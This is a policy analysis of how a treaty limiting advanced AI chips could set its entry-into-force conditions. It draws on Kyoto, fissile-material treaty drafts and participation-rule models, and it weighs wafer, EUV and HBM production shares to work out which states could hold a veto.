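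The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force without states holding up to 45 per cent of the counted emissions, so no state could block it alone when it opened for signature. The United States then decided not to ratify, which used up 36.1 of the 45 points and left 8.9. Russia's share was almost twice that, so the protocol could not enter into force without Russia. Japan's share was less than half a point too small to give it a veto as well.

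Australia's refusal removed another 2.1 points and left 6.8 to spare, which made Japan a blocking state too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, said the European Union depended on both Russia and Japan, and thought the three together had the required 55 per cent. By the official table, the 15 states then in the EU, Russia and Japan had 50.1 per cent, so they also needed some of the smaller emitters. After Japan ratified in 2002, whether the protocol entered into force depended on Russia.

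The blocking formula therefore needs a term for states that have already refused. If their combined share is r, a remaining state can block when its own share is greater than 1 − T − r. In the invented example, C has 12 per cent and cannot block alone at two-thirds. Once B has refused, C can block, because any further refusal above 8.3 points is enough. A state that cannot block when the drafters choose the threshold may be able to a few years later, after others have refused.

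Russia used its position at least twice. At a conference in Bonn in July 2001, governments agreed how much carbon each state could count as absorbed by managed forests. Russia's allowance was at least 17 million tonnes a year. At the next conference, in Marrakesh that autumn, Russia threatened to block agreement unless it received more, according to edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks*. UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a draft dated 9 November, set the allowance at 25 million tonnes. UNFCCC's version dated the next day raised it to 33 million, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2001) reported that ministers adopted that figure.

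The increase in Russia's figure from 17 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year was worth about 80 million tonnes over the five-year first commitment period. Officially, the change corrected an error in the earlier text. Russia's complaint may have been valid, but the timing suggests that its veto helped it get the increase.

The larger concession was on trade. The EU had insisted that Russia raise its domestic energy prices to world levels before joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). In May 2004 the EU dropped the demand and backed Russian entry, and Russia promised to move ahead on Kyoto, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004) quotes President Vladimir Putin as saying that the EU had "met us halfway" and that this would help Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol that November.

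Neither side formally acknowledged a bargain. The best evidence for one comes from *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (2007), for which Henry and Sundstrom interviewed 14 people in Moscow and Washington. An economist at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, told them that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU gave up its demand on gas prices. Henry and Sundstrom conclude that Putin also cared about Russia's image in Europe, but that image alone cannot explain why he waited after his prime minister announced in September 2002 that Russia would ratify.

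Russia could easily meet its Kyoto target. The protocol limited its emissions to their 1990 level, and they had fallen by an estimated 30 per cent by 2000 as Soviet-era industry collapsed, so Russia could sell the difference as credits. Estimates in 2001 put the possible income at between $4 billion and $35 billion a year, but a 2004 report put it at between $150 million and $2 billion without American buyers. The American refusal had therefore reduced what Russia stood to gain from ratifying, while making its ratification more valuable to everyone else. Putin had good reason to look undecided, and Henry and Sundstrom argue that he let prominent critics of the protocol keep talking to give that impression.

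Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol* gives 16 February 2005 as the date of entry into force. Iceland had become the 55th state to ratify in 2002, so for more than two years only the emissions-share requirement remained unmet. Waiting secured Russia's agreement to the rules, but Russia showed little enthusiasm for applying them. It was the last industrialised state to submit its first full emissions inventory, doing so only in early 2007.

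A member like that would do more harm to a chip treaty, because inspectors need a producer's daily cooperation inside its fabs. Putin could bargain for years because he faced almost no domestic check on when to ratify. The Netherlands or South Korea might find that harder, but either could end up in Russia's position if a larger producer refused.

### Plants and stockpiles as the test

Capability tests have fewer precedents than share thresholds. The closest proposals concern a fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. Making these materials requires specialised plants to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing), much as making advanced chips requires specialised fabs. A drafter could therefore require every state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant to ratify.

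Russia has come close to asking for this. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, Russia supports a verifiable ban that includes every state with an enrichment programme. But Russia could want all of those states to join the treaty without wanting each of them to have a veto.

A clause that required every state that enriches uranium would reach well beyond the nuclear-armed states. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium for civilian reactors. Brazil's small plant would give it the same power to block the treaty as Russia, which has the world's largest enrichment industry. A minimum plant size would help, but any minimum high enough to exclude small civilian plants might also exclude a small military one, which the treaty would most need to cover. The problem is smaller for chips, because a fab that starts only a few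 hundred wafers a month cannot supply many large data centres.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, chose a looser test for its draft treaty, *Draft FM(C)T Article-by-article explanation* (2009). As WISE International's *Draft fissile materials cutoff pact* describes it, the treaty would take effect after 40 states had ratified, including at least four that held a "significant quantity" of fissile material (roughly enough for one nuclear weapon) outside international safeguards. Both numbers were provisional. The draft avoided a list of required states like the one in the CTBT.

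The draft requires ratification by only four qualifying states, not all of them, which almost removes the veto. If the nine nuclear-armed states are the ones that qualify, six of them would have to refuse to ratify before the treaty was blocked. But the United States, Russia, Britain and France could satisfy the test on their own, and they would give up little by ratifying because they stopped producing fissile material for weapons decades ago. India and Pakistan, whose production the ban would stop, could remain outside. A chip treaty that required ratification by any three states with advanced fabs could likewise enter into force with three minor hosts while the main producer stayed out.

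A stockpile test also depends on facts that governments hide. China worries about revealing how much fissile material it has, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. Fabs are easier to identify because they cost billions of dollars and their owners advertise them, although an outsider cannot always tell which process node a production line has reached.

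Other governments have preferred to name the required states. France's 2015 draft, circulated by the United Nations (2015), and an American draft of 2006 both make entry into force depend on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Israel, which strongly opposes the treaty, could not stop it from taking effect under either draft, but could do so under a test that covered every state with a reprocessing plant.

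No government has had to ratify under any of these clauses. Podvig (2024), in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*, notes that efforts to achieve the treaty began more than three decades ago, and states are still calling for negotiations to begin. The proposals are useful drafting models, but they cannot show how a capability test would work in practice.

### What the formal models add

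Economists study all these conditions as minimum participation rules, mostly in environmental treaties. They usually start from free-riding, in which a state benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* examines why states that would like to free-ride accept a rule that makes it harder. It models the treaty as a three-stage game that determines both the participation rule and the number of states that sign.

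An invented example shows why a rule about when the treaty takes effect can help. Suppose four equal states each lose 3 units by taking part, and each participant's restraint gives all four a benefit of 1. If the other three join, a state gets 3 by staying out but only 1 (4 minus 3) by joining, so it stays out. The others can make the same calculation, and the treaty fails. If the treaty takes effect only when all four ratify, staying out brings nothing and joining still brings 1, so each state has a reason to join.

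The logic weakens when states differ in size and the rule allows some to stay out. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) models unequal countries negotiating the rule. Requiring full participation would be efficient, but in some equilibria the countries agree on a rule that lets at least one of them free-ride. This can happen when a country has bargaining power in the negotiation.

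In the example of the four chip producers, C has to ratify if the threshold is 90 per cent. If C persuades the others to accept 88 per cent, the treaty can start with A, B and D, and C can keep selling chips without limits. The two-point cut would look like a technical concession. Drafters should therefore check which states could stay out at each proposed figure, especially if the producer asking for a slightly lower one has a share just large enough to make its ratification necessary.

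States can also reward others for joining, as the EU arguably did with Russia. *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024) models "supporters" that stay outside an agreement and commit to paying other countries to join. The minimum participation rule applies to the number of supporters. Under a certain condition, every country except the supporters joins. In the paper's simulations, agreements were larger and produced greater relative gains when countries differed more in how much they benefited from cutting pollution. Differences in the cost of cutting it had little effect on the size of agreements.

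The idea of payment is more useful for a chip treaty than the exact arrangement. Governments that fear advanced AI most could compensate the Netherlands or South Korea for lost sales. But some of them, such as the United States, could not do so from outside the treaty, because they would be among the states it was most important to bind.

These results come from simplified games, and there is limited evidence that such rules work. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which tested a model in laboratory experiments, noted that little was known about how well these rules promote cooperation. A model that counts only a treaty's own costs and benefits can also miss a lot, as with Kyoto, where Russia's main reward concerned trade.

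A state that stays out of a chip treaty avoids the cost of compliance, as it would with a pollution treaty, but it can also take over the customers that the parties turn away. With A, B and C under limits, D would have a strong incentive to build more fabs, so it may not be safe to ignore even if its share on the reference date is only 8 per cent.

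## What to count: leading-edge wafers, lithography tools and high-bandwidth memory

The choice of what a production criterion measures can determine which states hold a veto before negotiators discuss a percentage. For AI chips, the obvious candidates are the wafers that become processors, the lithography machines that print the circuits, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies the processors with data. Taiwan leads in wafers, the Netherlands in lithography and South Korea in memory. None of the AI treaty drafts defines these products for entry into force, so drafters would have to adapt definitions from industry statistics and export controls.

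### Counting wafers

Wafer starts per month, the usual measure of a fab's size, is the largest number of wafers the fab can begin processing in a month. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has begun to compile these figures by location. *The chip landscape*, which it published in December 2025, covers 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were already producing chips.

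Wafers come in several sizes, so the OECD converts them to 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer, the size every advanced fab uses, has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. SEMI, the association of chip equipment suppliers, counts 12-inch wafers instead. It expected world capacity at 7 nm and newer nodes to pass 1 million wafers a month in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025). That is about 2.3 million in the OECD's units. A clause with a minimum fab size, such as the 5,000 wafers in the sample capability test, therefore has to state the wafer's diameter.

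Wafer starts do not measure how many working chips a fab produces. Two fabs that each start 20,000 wafers a month count equally, even if 80 per cent of the chips work at one and 40 per cent at the other. The measure also counts an idle fab at full capacity. This is probably an advantage for a treaty, because an idle fab can restart, and a government could not change its share by slowing production just before the reference date.

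Counting finished AI processors would fit the treaty's purpose more closely, but it would miss production lines that could switch to making them. A line that makes 5 nm phone processors this year can make AI processors next year.

The harder problem is deciding which wafers count as leading-edge. Process node names, which industry would use, are a poor basis for a legal test. They once roughly tracked the size of features on the chip, but the OECD explains that below 14/16 nm, new names came to reflect changes in transistor design and marketing decisions more than a steady reduction in size. Each manufacturer picks its own names, so one company's 5 nm process need not match another's.

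TechInsights' market review *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 as 2 nm devices that reached the market before TSMC's first. Intel, however, calls the Panther Lake process 18A. If a clause covered "2 nm or newer", someone would have to decide whether 18A qualified, and a manufacturer could try to avoid the clause by renaming its next process.

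### Where to draw the line

The OECD's narrowest class covers nodes below 6 nm. This cutoff has some physical basis, because the OECD says a fab needs EUV lithography to build nodes of 5 nm or smaller. Most current AI processors also fall within the class. EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that new AI chips would be a main source of demand for 5/4 nm and newer processes.

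The drawback of this test is that it would not count any output from Chinese fabs, which cannot buy EUV machines and which make AI chips at about 7 nm. China would have no veto, but the ratifying states could reach 100 per cent of the class while Chinese fabs went on making AI processors outside the treaty.

The OECD also has a class for advanced logic chips, defined as those below 20 nm. Using it would include China's AI chips, but also much capacity with little bearing on AI. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, lists 12 nm as its most advanced process and would add to the American share.

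US export controls offer a definition that depends less on node names. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricts equipment that helps China make "advanced-node integrated circuits". For logic chips, the term covers the 16/14 nm node and below, as well as any chip with non-planar transistors. A non-planar transistor has a channel that stands up from the wafer's surface instead of lying flat in it as in a planar transistor; current flows through this channel. An engineer can see the difference under an electron microscope, whatever the manufacturer calls the process. The OECD reports that manufacturers had to switch to non-planar transistors for nodes below 22 nm, so the American test and the OECD's advanced logic class should cover nearly the same fabs.

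However, a treaty should not copy the American term whole, because it also includes some memory chips. The treaty's definition has to include the word "logic". The OECD puts South Korea's capacity for commodity memory, meaning DRAM (a computer's working memory) and NAND flash (its storage), at 4.58 million wafers a month. That is almost three times Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic, and most current memory production uses nodes between 6 and 22 nm. If the clause counted all advanced wafers together, South Korea would probably replace Taiwan as the largest producer, and a treaty could nearly reach its threshold while covering few of the fabs that make AI processors.

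American subsidy rules show how to write separate physical tests for each kind of chip. The eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, defines older logic chips as the 28 nm generation or earlier, and specifies a gate length of 28 nm or more for planar transistors. It defines older memory chips as DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) above 18 nm, or NAND with fewer than 128 layers.

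Transistor density would give drafters a finer scale for logic. It is the number of transistors on a chip divided by the chip's area. NVIDIA's published figures for three generations of AI processor show how it works:

| Processor | Process | Transistors | Area | Density per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 26 million |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 66 million |
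| H100 | 5 nm class | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 million |

A cut-off of 50 million transistors per square millimetre would include the A100 and the H100 but leave out the V100. At 80 million, only the H100 would qualify. A weakness of this test is that density depends on a chip's design as well as the manufacturing process. On-chip memory packs transistors more tightly than the circuits that connect a chip to other components, so the same production line can make chips with quite different densities.

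Drafters could measure standard circuits, so that a manufacturer could not change the result by altering a product. Intel engineers have proposed a weighted average of two such circuits, with 60 per cent of the weight on a simple logic gate and 40 per cent on a flip-flop, which stores one bit. An inspector would need the dimensions of both circuits or a sample to measure.

For an AI treaty, the best line is probably between the OECD's two classes, which would include 7 nm logic and exclude 12 nm. The definition could require a non-planar transistor and a density of at least 50 million on the standard circuits. That would cover China's AI chips but not GlobalFoundries' 12 nm fabs. The OECD does not publish capacity by density, so a drafter estimating which states would hold a veto has to use nodes.

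### Taiwan's share and TSMC's share

In September 2025 Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million advanced logic wafers a month, in 8-inch equivalents. The United States had 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. The OECD assigns fabs by location, so TSMC's Arizona plant counts as American.

Taiwan, the United States and China together have capacity for 2.78 million wafers a month, and Taiwan has 56 per cent of that. Its share of world capacity must be lower, because South Korea and several other countries also make advanced logic. The OECD counts 48 fabs capable of making it, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, which gives a world total of about 3.5 million. On that rough estimate, Taiwan has about 45 per cent of world capacity, the United States 24 per cent and China 11 per cent.

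Descriptions of the AI supply chain often give a much higher number. According to the notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. Both figures can be true, because TSMC's market share includes chips from its fabs outside Taiwan, and "most advanced" leaves out most of what the OECD counts below 20 nm.

Taiwan's share of capacity depends heavily on which class of chip is counted. I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* reports TrendForce estimates that in 2023 Taiwan had nearly 80 per cent of capacity at 7 nm and newer, which TrendForce called the EUV generation. With a cut-off of 16/14 nm, Taiwan had 68 per cent, the United States 12, South Korea 11 and China 8. The OECD's figure for Taiwan is lower, although its cut-off is almost the same. Two years of construction explain part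 of the gap. The two sources also count different fabs. TrendForce covered foundries, which make chips for other companies, while the OECD also includes fabs that make chips for their owner, and Intel has many of these in the United States.

TSMC's share also depends on how the market is defined. It had 72 per cent of foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Global Foundry Market Hits Record $47.95 bn in Q1 2026* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects its share this year to be 44 per cent of a wider market that includes companies making non-memory chips for themselves.

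Taiwan has more than a third of production on every estimate, so it could block alone at a two-thirds threshold. But the choice of estimate affects whether other states would have a veto. If Taiwan had 90 per cent of the counted wafers, no other state could have more than 10 per cent, so only Taiwan would have a veto even at a 90 per cent threshold. With Taiwan at 45 per cent, the United States and China could each block at the 90 per cent threshold too.

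The choice between counting foundries and counting all fabs might decide whether China or South Korea gets a veto. On TrendForce's figures for 2023, South Korea could block a 90 per cent threshold but China could not. On the OECD's figures, China could block it and South Korea may fall just short. The OECD ranks South Korea below China until South Korea's planned fabs open. China's negotiators would presumably prefer the OECD's count, even though the OECD thinks its figures understate Chinese capacity.

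### Lithography machines

The tool indicator is much easier to define because an EUV machine prints patterns with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which, unlike a node name, is a physical property. The natural unit is a complete machine shipped during the reference year, counted toward the state where the manufacturer assembled it.

ASML was still the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools in October 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that it sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026. *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026), from the Turkish technology publication DonanımHaber, reports 44 deliveries of ASML's standard EUV model in 2025 and an expected output of about 65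 in 2026.

On this definition the Netherlands has 100 per cent of world production, so a threshold of 10 per cent would give the Dutch government the same veto as a threshold of 90 per cent. The clause would in effect be a named list with one entry, except that it would adjust if another state began to make the machines before the reference date.

An EUV criterion would help the parties control the growth of leading-edge capacity. It would do little about machines that fabs already own, and nothing about processors that Chinese fabs make without EUV. It would also cover tools that aren't used to make processors, because memory manufacturers now use EUV for some DRAM.

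#### EUV or all advanced tools

A wider class could include immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The OECD says nodes at 40 nm and below depend on them, and Chinese fabs use them repeatedly on the same layer to make chips at around 7 nm. Including them would bring the indicator closer to covering the whole supply of AI processors.

The Netherlands would almost certainly keep its veto. ASML sold 45 immersion machines and 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, for a total of 62. Nikon in Japan also makes immersion machines, but it would have had to sell at least seven that quarter to give Japan more than 10 per cent of the combined class, and thus a veto at a 90 per cent threshold. Its recent sales have probably been well below that.

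Including every lithography machine in the class would change Japan's position, because Canon and Nikon sell many simpler machines for older chips and other uses, and a unit count would treat each of these as equal to an EUV machine. Counting revenue instead would partly correct for this, since ASML's figures imply an average price of about €240 million for an EUV machine and €41 million for its other machines. But prices also reflect ASML's monopoly, which is no reason to give the Netherlands a larger share. Counting only EUV machines avoids the problem.

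#### Machines shipped or machines installed

Counting installed machines would move the veto from the state that makes them to the states that host fabs. ASML's sales by destination give a rough idea of those states' shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan accounted for 32 per cent of equipment sales, South Korea for 31, China for 23 and the United States for 13. China appears because the figures cover all of ASML's lithography machines. If these were production shares, no state could block a two-thirds threshold alone, because Taiwan and South Korea both fall just under a third. At a 90 per cent threshold, each of the four could block, but the Netherlands could not, because it buys very few of its own machines.

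It seems better to measure chip production in wafers and use the tool indicator only for the states that make the tools. Lithography machines work for many years, so an installed count would include a state that bought 50 in the past and can go on making chips even if ASML never ships it another. But it would measure fab capacity a second time, and less accurately, because machines differ in output. The newest standard EUV model processes 230 wafers an hour, and ASML plans to introduce one in early 2027 that processes 260. ASML also sells upgrades that raise the output of machines already in a fab. Two states with equal numbers of machines could therefore have quite different capacity.

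#### Final assembly or critical components

Germany makes all of the mirrors in ASML's machines, and the United States makes all of the light sources. If a criterion counted these parts as separate products, each country would have the same veto as the Netherlands, whatever the threshold.

Counting components, like naming Germany in an annex, would add little to the treaty while only ASML can turn the parts into a working machine. Final assembly is also easier to verify, since it is hard to conceal the work of a factory that ships a machine every few days at about €240 million each. Components would matter more if a company outside the treaty learned to assemble EUV machines but still needed German mirrors.

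Counting finished machines is more reliable than dividing each machine's value among the states that contribute to it, as some drafters may want to do. Dividing the value would lower the Dutch share below 100 per cent and might remove the other two vetoes. But it would require the prices ASML pays its suppliers and an estimate of what its own subsidiaries charge one another, which the company could adjust.

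### High-bandwidth memory

Each HBM stack consists of DRAM chips joined by vertical wires called through-silicon vias. US export controls suggest a workable legal test for HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling it in December 2024, under a rule that identifies it by bandwidth density, which is the amount of data a stack can transfer each second divided by the area it covers. Anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre qualifies. A stack that covers 110 mm² and transfers 800 gigabytes a second has a bandwidth density of about 7. A company cannot avoid the test by giving HBM another name.

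HBM's advantage as an indicator is that it is closely tied to AI. Phones and ordinary computers do not use it, and inspectors could recognise a current AI chip partly by its large amount of HBM, according to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website. Counting HBM also covers processors that use it, whatever node they are made on. The main gap is AI chips that do not use HBM. Some keep their data in memory on the chip itself, and others use ordinary DRAM, which is slower but may be good enough for running a finished model.

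#### Bits, stacks or revenue

High-bandwidth memory can be counted in stacks, gigabytes or revenue, and the three can give different answers. Suppose that one supplier sells 100 stacks of 24 gigabytes at $300 each and another sells 80 stacks of 36 gigabytes at $540 each. The first has 56 per cent of the stacks, 45 per cent of the gigabytes and 41 per cent of the revenue. Under a 50 per cent individual-share test, the first supplier's state would be required if the treaty counted stacks, but not if it counted gigabytes or revenue.

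Analysts publish revenue shares most often, but revenue is the worst of the three measures for a treaty because prices are so volatile. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts that the average price will dip in 2026, then surge in 2027 as the newest generation, HBM4, gains market share. A state whose companies led in HBM4 could gain a veto without producing any more memory. Prices may already be raising Micron's share of revenue above its share of output. Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans $9.6 billion HBM fab in Japan* cites TrendForce data in which the company has 20 per cent of shipments but is moving towards a quarter of the market.

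Stacks are easy to count but vary in height, and suppliers keep adding layers. Counting bits is probably best because it measures how much memory AI processors can receive. A fast stack would count the same as a slow one of equal capacity, but the bandwidth test already excludes memory that is too slow to matter.

#### Where the memory comes from

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18. The figures add up to 101 because of rounding. They appear to measure revenue and are broken down by company, so converting them into shares for states requires some assumptions.

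South Korea has about 82 per cent of HBM production if SK Hynix and Samsung make all their HBM at home. SK Hynix still leads, but over the year its share fell from 64 per cent to 50 while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33. One reason is that Samsung was the first to complete validation of HBM4, while SK Hynix ran into technical delays, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). This shift hardly matters for a treaty, because the two firms' combined share was 79 per cent in each of the previous four quarters and 83 per cent in the latest, enough to give South Korea a veto throughout.

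Micron's share is harder to assign to one country. The company is American, but Fortune reported in January 2025 that it designed its HBM in the United States, made the memory chips in Japan, and packaged and tested them in Taiwan. In July 2026 TrendForce still described Micron's Hiroshima site as a key base for the kind of DRAM used in its HBM4. A treaty that counted memory fabrication would therefore assign most of Micron's 18 per cent to Japan. One that counted stacking would assign most of it to Taiwan, and a growing part to Singapore once the packaging plant Micron planned to open there in 2026 reached volume production.

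At a 90 per cent threshold, where Micron makes its HBM chips determines who has a veto. If it made them all in Hiroshima, Japan's share would be 18 per cent, enough for a veto. But Micron also makes DRAM in Taiwan, and if each place supplied half, Japan and Taiwan would have 9 per cent each and neither could block alone.

Fabrication is probably the better test. DRAM fabs cost more and take longer to build than stacking lines, so they are harder for a state outside the treaty to replace. A party that made the memory chips could also refuse to send them to a non-party for stacking. But a non-party that already makes ordinary DRAM might only need to learn stacking to produce HBM, and a test of existing HBM fabrication would not include it. Each of the newest stacks also sits on a logic chip. Zeng reports that Samsung makes this base chip for HBM4 at 4 nm, so a careless definition could count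 it both as part of the memory and as leading-edge logic.

China is the most likely newcomer of this kind. Counterpoint lists no Chinese supplier of HBM, but ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has become the fourth-largest maker of DRAM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that CXMT had 9 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 38 per cent for Samsung, 29 for SK Hynix and 21 for Micron.

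Widening the indicator from HBM to all DRAM would bring China close to a veto under a 90 per cent threshold if production is assigned by company, and would probably give it one if production is assigned by fab location. The OECD notes that Samsung has memory fabs in China, and it ranks China second in the world for commodity memory capacity, at 2.37 million wafers a month. But the wider indicator would mostly measure memory for phones and personal computers, and a treaty that already counts logic wafers at 7 nm could include China more directly.

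### Which states could block

The table applies the blocking rule to the best recent shares. A state can block alone if its share exceeds 33.3 per cent under a two-thirds threshold, or 10 per cent under a 90 per cent threshold. The wafer shares use a rough world total of 3.5 million, and the HBM shares are based on the assumption that Micron does all its memory fabrication in Japan and all its stacking in Taiwan.

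| Indicator | Largest shares | Block alone at two-thirds | Block alone at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers below 20 nm, September 2025 | Taiwan 45%, United States 24%, China 11% | Taiwan | Taiwan, United States, China and possibly South Korea |
| EUV machines shipped, 2026 | Netherlands 100% | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| HBM by memory fabrication, second quarter of 2026 | South Korea 82%, Japan 18% | South Korea | South Korea, Japan |
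| HBM by stacking, second quarter of 2026 | South Korea 82%, Taiwan 18% | South Korea | South Korea, Taiwan |
| Wafers, EUV machines and HBM fabrication all required | – | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea | Taiwan, United States, China, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan |

China's place in the wafer row is the least secure. Its 11 per cent share is based on an estimated world total, and it would lose its veto if that total were above 3.9 million. If the cut-off were below 6 nm, China would have no share. South Korea would then probably be the second blocking state under a 90 per cent threshold, and the American position would depend on how much of the new capacity in Arizona and at Intel had started production.

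If a treaty requires the threshold to be met for every indicator, a state that can block any one of them can block the treaty. At a two-thirds threshold, three states that each dominate a different production step would all have to ratify, even though none of them could block more than one indicator. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all three doing so would be 73 per cent.

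In that version, neither the United States nor China could block the treaty alone, but together they have about 35 per cent of the counted wafers, just enough to stop the others from reaching two-thirds. The treaty could take effect with only one of them, which may not reassure whichever ratified first.

Raising all three thresholds to 90 per cent gives a veto to exactly the six states on the short list in the discussion of named lists. The match is partly luck, because China is so close to the cutoff. Still, drafters could spend months negotiating definitions of wafers, tools and memory and produce the same six vetoes as a one-line annex naming those states.

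Combining the indicators more loosely removes vetoes but can let the treaty take effect before the states that make most advanced logic chips have joined. If the treaty required two-thirds of production on any two of the three indicators, the Netherlands and South Korea could meet the tool and memory requirements by themselves, and the treaty would take effect covering at most about a tenth of advanced logic capacity.

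An average of the three shares has a similar fault. The Netherlands would have a third of the index from EUV machines alone, and Taiwan only about 15 per cent. The other states could then reach 85 per cent without Taiwan, whose fabs make most AI processors.

Drafters can set a different threshold for each indicator or leave an indicator out. A two-thirds threshold for logic wafers and for HBM would require Taiwan and South Korea to join, while Dutch participation would depend on the terms on which parties trade equipment. This would leave a gap in lithography tools, but that gap would take longer to matter than one in processors or memory.

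## Assigning production to a state, and the case of Taiwan

Before anyone can calculate a state's share of production, a treaty needs a rule that assigns each factory to a state. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, but one of its factories is in Arizona and most of its shareholders live outside Taiwan. The treaty could count the Arizona wafers as American or Taiwanese, and such choices can determine whether a state has a veto.

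### Location, headquarters, ownership or control

A drafter can assign output by the location of the fab, the headquarters of the company, the nationality of its owners, or legal control over what the fab makes and where the chips go. The OECD counts by location, so it lists Micron among the five largest chip producers in Japan. Market researchers publish company shares, which are closer to a count by headquarters.

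| Site | Product | By location | By headquarters | Other state with a legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm logic | United States | Taiwan | – |
| TSMC, Nanjing | 16 nm logic | China | Taiwan | United States |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | China | South Korea | United States |
| Micron, Hiroshima | DRAM for HBM | Japan | United States | – |
| ASML, Veldhoven | EUV machines | Netherlands | Netherlands | United States |

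The last column reflects American export controls, which reach foreign factories through the American equipment or parts they use.

TSMC's Nanjing fab is small, but how it is counted could determine whether China has a veto. TSMC planned it for 20,000 12-inch wafers a month at 16 nm, or 45,000 in the OECD's 8-inch units. A headquarters rule would count those wafers as Taiwan's and cut China's capacity for logic below 20 nm from 390,000 wafers a month to about 345,000. Out of a world total of roughly 3.5 million, China's share would fall from 11 per cent to 9.9, just too little to block a 90 per cent threshold. South Korea would gain Samsung's Texas wafers and might pass 10 per cent. The United States would lose those wafers and TSMC's Arizona wafers but gain those from Intel's fabs in Ireland and Israel, so it would probably keep its veto.

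A headquarters rule would also assign Micron's HBM to the United States, wherever the company made it. Japan would then lose its veto, which came only from Micron's memory fabrication in Hiroshima. If the treaty required 90 per cent of logic wafers, EUV machines and HBM, assigning production by location would give six states a veto. Assigning it by headquarters would probably give a veto to only four (Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands).

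The South Korean fabs in China would matter only if the treaty counted ordinary memory. In that case, China would fall just short of a veto at a 90 per cent threshold if the treaty assigned DRAM by company. If the treaty assigned it by location instead, China would have a veto if Wuxi supplied just a twentieth of SK Hynix's output.

ASML is the simplest case, because its headquarters and its final assembly of EUV machines are both in the Netherlands. Its sites in California, Connecticut and Berlin supply parts. The two rules would assign its production to different states only if it began assembling complete machines abroad. The OECD's database does not yet cover manufacturing equipment, so a depositary could not use it for official figures on ASML's sites.

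Ownership is a poor basis for assigning production to states. Foreign investors hold roughly 70 per cent of TSMC. If the treaty divided output by shareholders' nationality, Taiwan's 45 per cent of logic capacity would shrink to about 14 per cent, and Taiwan could no longer prevent a two-thirds threshold from being met. Shares also change hands every day, and an investment fund in one country may hold them for savers in another. Drafters could instead count only controlling stakes, which would settle most joint ventures but otherwise produce much the same result as a headquarters rule.

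Legal control seems closer to the treaty's purpose, since the parties want to know who can keep chips out of undeclared data centres. But several states may have legal control over the same fab. China can send inspectors into the Wuxi plant or close it. The United States can refuse licences for its equipment, and South Korea can restrict the technology that the parent company sends there. If each state could claim the plant's output, national shares of production would add up to more than 100 per cent. The United States could also claim much of the world's production, because nearly every advanced fab uses American tools.

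Location is probably the best rule for assigning production in an entry-into-force condition. Only the host government can give inspectors a right of entry, and a company cannot change a fab's location by re-registering in another state. Headquarters still matter for the treaty's obligations. For example, a party could promise to prevent companies headquartered there from building fabs in states outside the treaty, even though those fabs would not count towards its share of production.

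### What ship registration can hide

In shipping treaties, a ship's legal location can be far from the people who control it. A ship takes the nationality of the state that registers it, and an owner in Greece can register a ship in Liberia without moving its office or its crew. Many treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) take effect only when the ratifying states have a set share of the world's registered tonnage, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands carry great weight, although most of the owners are elsewhere. In 2023 Liberia's accession supplied the tonnage that a convention on ship recycling still needed to take effect.

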